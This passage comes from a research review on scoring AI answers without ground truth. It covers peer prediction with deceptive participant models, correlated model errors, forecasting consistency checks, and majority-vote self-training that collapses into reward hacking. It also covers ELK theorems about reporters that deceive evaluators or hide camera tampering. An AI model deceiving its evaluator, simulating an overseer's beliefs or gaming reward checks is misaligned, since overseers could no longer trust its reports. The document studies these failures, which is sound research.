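|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% | 75% | 69% |
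| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% | 58% |

The smallest experts did well with the larger participants, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-7B did just as well with participants a fourteenth of its size as with participants its own size, and Qwen2.5-3B was close to useless with all three of these participants, although it reached 70% with Mistral-7B. Since a developer couldn't choose an expert by size alone, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers and keeping the best. The method therefore uses a small amount of ground truth.

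### High scores and correct answers

Because an honest answer can still be wrong, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participants were four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They compared peer prediction with an AI judge and with a method based on the consistency of the answers. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness.

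| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The juror explanation doesn't account for this, since a source that adds little should make scores uninformative, not misleading. A developer with a trustworthy judge of that size would do better to have it judge the answers directly.

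Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the statistic itself, because a continuous score can never correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. This effect is real but too small to explain these results. If half the answers were correct, a normally distributed score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness. The effect also cannot turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

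The researchers prefer to compare average scores with average accuracy in each domain, which gives an overall correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores also tended to resist deception better in scientific subjects, which the researchers suggest is because models' priors differ less there. A developer who tested the method on mathematics and then used it on general knowledge would have favoured the less accurate answers.

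### When most participants lie

The training test had one deceptive participant in four. The consequences of adding more can be worked out for a yes-or-no question on which each model privately reaches the right answer 80% of the time. Suppose that liars reverse their answers and that the expert takes every answer at face value. An honest source then earns 0.066 on average when the target is honest too, and loses 0.205 when the target lies. For a lying source, the amounts are the other way round. Averaging over the other three participants gives:

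| Liars among the four | Average reward for an honest participant | Average reward for a liar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

Qiu and colleagues ran this test with Mistral-7B as the expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as the participants. When one participant was deceptive, it scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones.

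With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers kept their advantage when half the participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three deceptive participants. With this expert, a single participant's score fell on the whole if it switched to deception while the others did not change, even when most of the others were lying.

An expert can protect an honest minority if it learns from earlier questions which participants lie and interprets their answers accordingly. In the yes-or-no example, such an expert would give honest participants and liars the same reward, 0.066, because a reliably reversed answer is as informative as an honest one. Honest participants get a higher reward only if lying destroys information, as it does when a liar picks one of many wrong answers more or less at random. The theorems cover one participant deviating alone, and Qiu and colleagues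 leave protection against organized groups to future work.

### Errors that models share

Models can form a misleading majority without lying or colluding, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

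*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. The researchers asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the researchers' formula, the three provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07.

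Smaller studies also find that models share mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both companies' models confidently made some of the same mistakes, although the sample was too small to settle how common this is.

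For forecasts, Spiro reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. This exaggerates the problem because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so even two ideal forecasters have identical errors whenever they both say 0.7. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of shared error.

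Shared errors don't invalidate the first theorem, since the shared prior can include any pattern of correlation. The theorem guarantees that participants will report their personal answers, whether or not those are right. A high score is a sign of accuracy only if the answers are close to conditionally independent given the truth, so that any similarity between them comes from the truth. Shared errors undermine this condition. They also undermine the second theorem's assumption that priors are independent draws, because another model trained on much the same text adds less variety than the formula assumes.

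In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. One model's choice would help an expert predict the other's, so the model could earn a peer-prediction reward for answering a meaningless question. On real questions, the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth. Pooling 125 answers from five models gave no consistent gain in accuracy, and on forecasting questions it did no better than chance.

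The low correlation between frontier and small models suggests that including participants of very different abilities would be an improvement. A small expert is also less likely to expect the same mistakes as the participants. But if the source and the target share an error, the source's wrong answer still helps any expert predict the target's.

### Tests by other groups

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test. It applies the same log-ratio to peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, mostly with a human-written or expert reference in place of the target. On the four datasets with human ratings, the log-ratio's correlation with those ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 to 0.63 for an AI judge, GPT-5-mini.

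The order changed under attempts to inflate the scores without adding content, such as padding a text with empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. These tricks significantly raised the log-ratio score in 7 of 30 tests, compared with 18 to 26 for four AI judges. The judges also tended to overrate plausible but shallow text. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from very limited information more than one standard deviation higher than the originals.

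A different score resisted all 30 attempts. It splits the reference answer into claims, uses a language model to check which ones the new answer supports, and subtracts the new answer's support for claims from an unrelated reference. Like the multi-question repair for human raters, the subtraction keeps generic text from gaining anything, because such text supports both sets of claims. The score's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, below the judge's on every dataset. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of tricks, and they point out that a model trained against the score might discover others.

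The new score builds on *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), in which Robertson and Koyejo ask a language model whether two whole answers are about the same source. Across ten domains, they measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with one problematic answer. Under attack, this happened 70–77% of the time with their method and 54–67% with AI judges, where chance is 50%. They also proved that, in the worst case, the log-ratio needs exponentially more data than their yes-or-no question to certify that two answers share a lot of information. They see their score mainly as a measure of how much information an answer preserves, and accept that models could raise it by adding shared but unhelpful material.

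In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the log-ratio to train models that are not deceptive. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the target. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. But the log-ratio controls only how strongly each model trains on its own answer, and a lower value means stronger training, so the method most reinforces the answers that predicted the final one least. The models also take turns going last and learning from the pooled answer, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers did not test deception.

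### From rankings to probabilities

Qiu and colleagues' method ranks answers but doesn't estimate how likely each one is to be correct. Only the experts give probabilities, and these are for the wording of the target's answer. An answer that scores 0.3 may have a 90% or a 20% chance of being correct, depending on the question and the other participants. The researchers suggest converting many comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, but the ratings only show which model tends to do better.

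Asking the participants to answer with probabilities would not solve this. Suppose a model reports 0.9 whenever its actual estimate is 0.7, and 0.1 whenever its estimate is 0.3. An expert that accounts for this pattern can predict other models' answers as well from these reports as from honest ones, so the reward is the same. Mutual information depends on how well the reports distinguish cases, not on which numbers they use.

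Calibration therefore needs some information about which answers are correct. A developer could find the correct answers to a random sample of questions and record how often answers with a given score turn out to be right. The domain results imply that the developer would have to do this separately for each subject, because a high score was a good sign in mathematics and a bad one in general knowledge. The developer would also have to repeat it as training changed the answers.

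To make the model itself state calibrated probabilities, the developer would have to add a proper score for them. The outcomes for that score could come from the checked sample. They could also come from the other models' answers, corrected for error rates, but estimating those rates from agreement requires the models' answers to be independent given the correct answer, and language models' answers are not.

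## Checking an AI forecaster's probabilities against one another

A developer with only one AI forecaster and no other answers for comparison can ask it several related questions and check whether its probabilities are consistent. For example, if exactly one of two candidates must win an election and the forecaster gives each a 0.6 chance, the developer knows before the election that at least one forecast is wrong.

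Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple checks of this kind, but their scoring used a separate, improvised scale for each kind of check. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues scored ten kinds of check on a common scale and tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate.

### Generating the related questions

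Paleka and Sudhir's team started with 242 resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions by negating or paraphrasing a single question, or by combining two questions, A and B, into "A and B", "A or B" or "B, given that A happens".

Most random pairs make absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a language model rated the relevance of 2,000 possible combinations, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model rejected groups with faulty logic, for example if the resolution criteria for the "negation" didn't quite exclude the original event.

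The forecaster answered every question separately, because a model that sees A and its negation together can simply make the two probabilities add up to 1. The researchers tested eight models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on about 500 groups of questions for each check.

### The profit a trader could guarantee

The main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee if the forecasts were market prices. Payments work as in the self-resolving market, except that the real outcome replaces the last forecast. A trader who moves a price from f to p therefore earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't.

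Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to each of two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. A trader who moves both prices to 0.5 loses 0.18 on the outcome that happens and gains 0.22 on the other, so the trader makes 0.04 either way. For an event with a forecast of a and its negation with a forecast of b, the largest profit a trader can guarantee is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when the forecasts a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those forecasts allow a profit of 0.057 because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

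The trader's profit is also the amount by which the new prices lower the total logarithmic loss, so an inconsistent forecaster could have had a lower total loss whatever happened. The same is true of the Brier loss. In the example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total Brier loss of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever outcome occurs, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50. The reduction of 0.02 equals the squared distance the forecasts moved, 0.1² + 0.1². When the rules concern only sums or orderings of probabilities, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts always lowers the total Brier loss by at least the squared distance moved.

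Consistent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, a forecaster who reports 0.99 for the event and 0.01 for its complement gives a trader no guaranteed profit, but has an expected total Brier loss of 1.94. A forecaster who reports 0.6 for both is inconsistent, but has an expected total loss of only 0.52.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

For each forecaster, Paleka and colleagues compared the average guaranteed profit with the Brier loss on the resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The third column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 0.5 to everything.

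| Check | Rule | Does always saying 0.5 pass? | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
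| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | P(A) is at most P(B) if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Split "or" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
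| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three checks that catch a forecaster who always says 0.5 had the highest correlations. Catching such a forecaster may be part of why they work, since the same forecaster can pass the other seven.

The evidence for the combined measure is weaker than it looks, partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with Brier loss at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the combined measure's correlations. A second measure, which scores each violation by how easily random noise could have produced it, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But these calculations included at most 14 forecasters, many of them versions of the same model. Even if the forecasters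 were independent, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.81.

A model that reasons well can still give inconsistent probabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks. On the news questions, its average violation was 0.06, twice that of GPT-4o-mini answering without step-by-step reasoning.

Paleka and colleagues later warned, in a paper on pitfalls in evaluation, that questions written from news articles after the event often contain clues to the answer, which makes the Brier losses on them less trustworthy. The researchers avoided one common clue in the platform questions by using only those originally due to resolve during the test period.

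Newer models do better on some simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on chains such as Bitcoin passing $200,000 and then $220,000. The outcomes in each test belonged to a single forecasting event, so the models could probably see them together. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about events and their negations separately in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.22.

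### A benchmark that resolves in 2028

Consistency checks are most useful for questions whose outcomes are far in the future. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write 900 questions that resolve by the start of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They then built 3,000 checks from these questions. Using step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the implication checks.

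A model that saw these questions in training couldn't have memorized the answers, because there weren't any yet. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether the less consistent forecasters of 2024 were also less accurate over three years. Until then, anyone using the benchmark has to assume that the correlation between consistency and accuracy found on questions that resolve within a few months also holds over years.

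### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasts guarantee avoidable losses, making them consistent should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that generates related questions, gets forecasts for them from GPT-4o-mini, and replaces the original forecast with the one the trader would choose.

A single correction for negation reduced the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.012, but worsened the Brier loss on the news questions from 0.185 to 0.204. Repeating the correction four times reduced the average negation violation to 0.004, but the average violation across all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046. Correcting for paraphrases or for expected evidence improved the Brier loss to between 0.171 and 0.176. The researchers concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and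 repeating the process to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question.

The guaranteed reduction is in the total loss on all the related questions, so the loss on the original question can still rise. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the change makes the first forecast worse, though it was exactly right. The expected total loss still falls by 0.015, because the second forecast improves more. Negated questions may have caused the same problem for GPT-4o-mini, since models can be worse at forecasting them. GPT-5.1's Brier loss, for example, was 0.176 on negated questions and 0.152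 on the originals.

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For their own method, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a group of related questions together with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, then give a new probability for each question. The training loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier loss on resolved outcomes, a penalty for inconsistency, and the distance from the original forecasts. The last column shows how much each method changed the gap between the sum of the probabilities and 1.

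| Method | Brier loss | Change in Brier loss | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.152 | – | – |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | 0.147 | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | 0.158 | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | 0.142 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | 0.138 | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no inconsistency penalty | 0.137 | −9.7% | −52% |
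| Trained model, no access to reasoning | 0.148 | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | 0.138 | −8.9% | −58% |

The trained model was both more accurate and more consistent, but consistency doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. Removing the penalty for inconsistency didn't significantly change the Brier loss, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the model on outcomes while showing it GPT-5.1's evidence, which teaches it which arguments to rely on.

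### Rewarding consistency

A measure that identifies good forecasters can stop working once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency and suggest using a second AI to search for checks that the forecaster will fail.

Even a perfect search wouldn't catch a forecaster that picks one complete future and gives every event in it a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Those forecasts satisfy all ten rules because they describe a possible world. If the forecaster picks each future with its true probability, its expected Brier loss on an event with a true probability of 0.7 is 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get by reporting 0.7. In the pitfalls paper, Paleka and colleagues describe a similar gamble that can win a benchmark scored on real outcomes. Someone forecasting the politics of 2025 from 2023 could pick a winner of the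 2024 election, make every other forecast as if that candidate had won, and beat every careful forecaster half the time.

### Training on a model's own majority vote

Most experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself use an even simpler check. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and measured its accuracy on separate competition problems. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers and was about double that of the untrained model.

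The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps, reached about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had started writing random-looking text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Identical answers always match one another, so they earn the maximum reward.

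A model can also collapse onto a wrong answer one problem at a time. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the wrong answer's share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 9%. If the right answer had started at 40% instead, the same training would have raised accuracy to 84%.

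He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the majority answer doesn't change and training keeps making it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier remedies for treating wrong labels as a fixed problem instead of examining how the damage develops during training.

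Taking more samples makes the majority more reliable only if the model's most likely answer is right. In the example, the right answer would win a vote of 32 samples by luck about a third of the time, but a vote of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates sampling error from systematic error and shows that the systematic error need not shrink as training data grows.

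### What predicts success or collapse

He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward. Its most common answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training increased its confidence in the answer it already gave most often.

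The best predictor of success was whether the model's confidence matched correctness before training, which depends on both the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen model specialized in mathematics remained stable when trained on mathematics by majority vote. A general Qwen model collapsed on science questions, and a Llama model got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

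Difficulty matters for the same reason. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model only on the third of DAPO problems where its answers agreed most, which can be selected without knowing the correct answers. The model went through the data three times without collapsing, and it was about as accurate as when trained on the whole set with correct answers.

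Small training sets are safer too. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model settled on one answer to each problem and then had little left to learn from the reward, so training did not push it toward giving every problem the same answer. He et al. found that training on a few problems the model mostly got wrong could correct its answers to two other problems. Training on wrong labels can therefore still help if the model's preferences are sound on other problems.

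Shafayat and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was to take the labels from the original model and keep them fixed, so that they didn't drift with the model. This worked about as well as the updated labels had at their best. The second was to check the model against correct answers to 1% of the problems, which was enough to show when to stop training.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across different wordings of a question, which turns the paraphrase check into a training signal. The accuracy of the model's majority answers remained stable, but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. A mistake the model makes with every wording would still earn a reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that researchers have not settled when training without labels works, and cites evidence that some gains come from test problems in the training data or from rewards unrelated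 to correctness.

### What happens to calibration

Majority-vote training can damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. Suppose a model's most common answer gets 60% of the votes on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of the questions. The vote share is then a calibrated estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right. If the right answer gets 20% of the votes on the other 40 questions, an answer drawn at random is right 44% of the time across all 100.

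After the model is trained to complete agreement on these questions, a single answer is right 60% of the time, but the vote share is always 100%. The vote share has a calibration error of 0.40 as a forecast of whether the answer is right, and its Brier loss has risen from 0.24 to 0.40. The majority answer is right as often as before, so the model has only learned to give it every time. A developer who needs a confidence estimate would do better to use the vote shares from before training.

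The same reward would make a good forecaster of uncertain events overconfident. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a model predicts it in 70% of its answers. In a vote of 32 answers, "yes" wins about 99% of the time, so a model whose reported probability is Brier-scored against the vote does best by reporting 0.99. That adds about 0.08 to its expected Brier loss against the real outcome, more than the 0.068 by which training on resolved outcomes reduced the loss on the Metaculus questions.

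## Training an AI to report what its evaluator cannot see

Consistency checks and majority votes use nothing from outside the model, but most training uses an outside evaluator who judges each answer from the available evidence. That evidence may leave out something the model knows.

### A diamond behind a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of these sequences stop thieves, but others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in those cases presumably has information about the swap or tampering. Eliciting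 latent knowledge is the problem of getting the AI to report that information when asked.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. One, a direct translator, puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree whenever people judge correctly, but the simulator scores better when people make mistakes because it reproduces them.

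Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 that the diamond is still in place, but expects the evaluator, who sees only the video, to say "yes" with probability 0.97. If the Brier rule scores the model's report against the evaluator's verdict, the best report is 0.97. This report bias of 0.95 raises the expected loss against the truth by 0.95², or about 0.90. A developer who checked the model's calibration against the verdicts would find nothing wrong, because the evaluator does say "yes" in 97% of such cases. Correcting for average error rates doesn't help, because the evaluator's mistakes are concentrated in the tampering cases. With average rates of e1 = 0.01 and e0 = 0.05, the correction would raise the best report to 0.98.

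### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that isn't truthful. So will a referee who ignores the linesmen's correct reports because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

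An agent can be honest in this sense without reporting a calibrated probability. It should say "no" whether it gives the diamond a 0.02 or a 0.49 chance of being in place.

Friedl and colleagues first show when rewarding true answers is enough. If an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right, so answering honestly is the same as answering truthfully. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent that makes near-optimal choices however its environment shifts must have learned a nearly accurate model of that environment. Once the model assigns the right answer a probability above 50%, that answer is the agent's best guess.

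But rewarding true answers requires an evaluator who knows them. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator will believe. The term broadens "human simulator" to include cases where the evaluator is a machine.

### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem for evaluators who make mistakes during training and another for those who don't. Both rest on these assumptions:

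- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The agent is not mistaken about what it observes.
- The reward is 1 if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The agent is robustly capable, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation that training covers.

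An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. In the vault example, the evaluator will probably say "yes" although the true answer is probably "no". If training includes any such mistake, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because on those questions the agent earns the highest reward only by giving the evaluator's most likely answer.

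This theorem also inherits the conditions of Richens and Everitt's result. The agent must make a single decision for a single reward, no one policy can be best in all circumstances, and the agent's answer must affect the reward only directly. An explanation that persuaded the evaluator would break the last condition, because it would affect the reward by changing the evaluator's beliefs. Even when these conditions hold, the result covers only "almost all" environments. The proof also requires the agent to know the answer better than the evaluator does, and the theorem it cites for this guarantees it only when the agent's observations determine the answer.

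A model that reports probabilities can do best by being dishonest even when the judge makes no learnable mistake. Suppose the model thinks an answer is 90% likely to be correct. The AI judge from the earlier example will probably accept that answer, so a model that can say only "correct" or "wrong" does best by being honest. A model that reports a probability does best by saying 0.73 instead of 0.9.

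### Evaluators who are perfect in training

The impossibility theorem covers feedback that is always right during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss subtle faults in some of the code the model evaluates later.

The theorem adds three premises to the shared list. First, training covers only some of the situations that could arise. Second, the evaluator makes mistakes in at least one of the other situations, and copying the evaluator there is much worse than being honest. Third, the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It follows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

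The proof compares two agents, one that aims to say what is true and one that aims to say what the evaluator will believe. Both earn identical rewards throughout training, so both are robustly capable there. An indifferent strategy could produce either agent, and they behave differently as soon as the evaluator is wrong.

The argument therefore depends mostly on indifference, the assumption that training could produce any agent with a perfect score. The simulator has a perfect score, so under this assumption training could produce it. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it also allows training to produce an honest agent. The paper's abstract states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, which is broader than the theorem. Real training starts from a particular model and tends to find some solutions more easily than others, so it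 may strongly favour one of two agents that score the same. The theorem does establish that a perfect training record alone can't show which agent the developer has.

### Why a proper score does not choose between them

Proper scoring theorems assume that the reporter wants the best expected score and that someone will calculate the score. Friedl and colleagues compare this with an auction in which bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. The auction works because the winner actually receives the object. A deployed model usually gets no reward for its answers, so they depend on the aims and habits it formed in training.

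The (q − m)² formula shows how little the score may contribute to this training. For example, an honest reporter and one that simulates the evaluator might disagree only about tampering, where the first reports 0.02 and the second 0.97.

| Training questions | What the score uses | Honest reporter's average Brier loss compared with the simulator's |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Verdicts or true outcomes | Equal |
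| 1% tampering | Evaluator's verdicts | 0.009 higher |
| 1% tampering | True outcomes | 0.009 lower |

In the first row, the Brier rule is strictly proper and the outcomes are real, but the rule can't distinguish the two reporters because both are honest on every training question. Even in the last row, true outcomes rule out only this simulator. Another one might detect the kinds of tampering that appeared in training and copy the evaluator on the rest.

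### What spot checks, peers and consistency could change

Spot checks make the reward depend on what is actually in the vault. If someone opens the vault after a random sample of episodes and the developer scores only those episodes, simulating the evaluator is no longer the best policy in any situation the sample covers. But spot checks can easily miss rare tampering. If tampering happens in 1% of episodes, 200 checks have a 13% chance of including no case of it. If the AI discovers a new method of tampering only after training, the checks can't have covered it, and the premises of the impossibility theorem hold again.

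Christiano and colleagues consider an easier way to get true answers, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. If the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could find, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer would then lose points. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would still get a perfect score, and it would fail when the AI exploits something that no person understands. Giving people AI assistants to extend their knowledge has a similar problem, because training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than producing an explanation that people can follow.

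Peer scores replace the human evaluator with other models, which may be able to detect the tampering. If those models report it honestly, the learnable mistakes disappear. But if they simulate the human evaluator, they reproduce the mistakes, and a new model scores best by simulating the evaluator too.

A developer could try to remove the reward for simulating the evaluator by grouping episodes by the evaluator's verdict, as in the method against raters who copy a chatbot. Among videos that the evaluator accepts, two simulators always answer "yes" and score zero. If the diamond is missing in 5% of those episodes, two accurate, honest reporters score 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095. But two reporters that agree on an irrelevant feature present in half of the videos score 0.5. Grouping therefore removes the reward for simulation but can still reward reports of an irrelevant feature more than honest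 ones.

Consistency rewards compare a reporter's answers across situations. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical episodes in which tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions the tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious. But a dishonest reporter can learn to play what they call the "look consistent game". They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They describe their argument as far from conclusive, however, and hope that cheating consistently might take so much computation that honesty becomes the easier solution.

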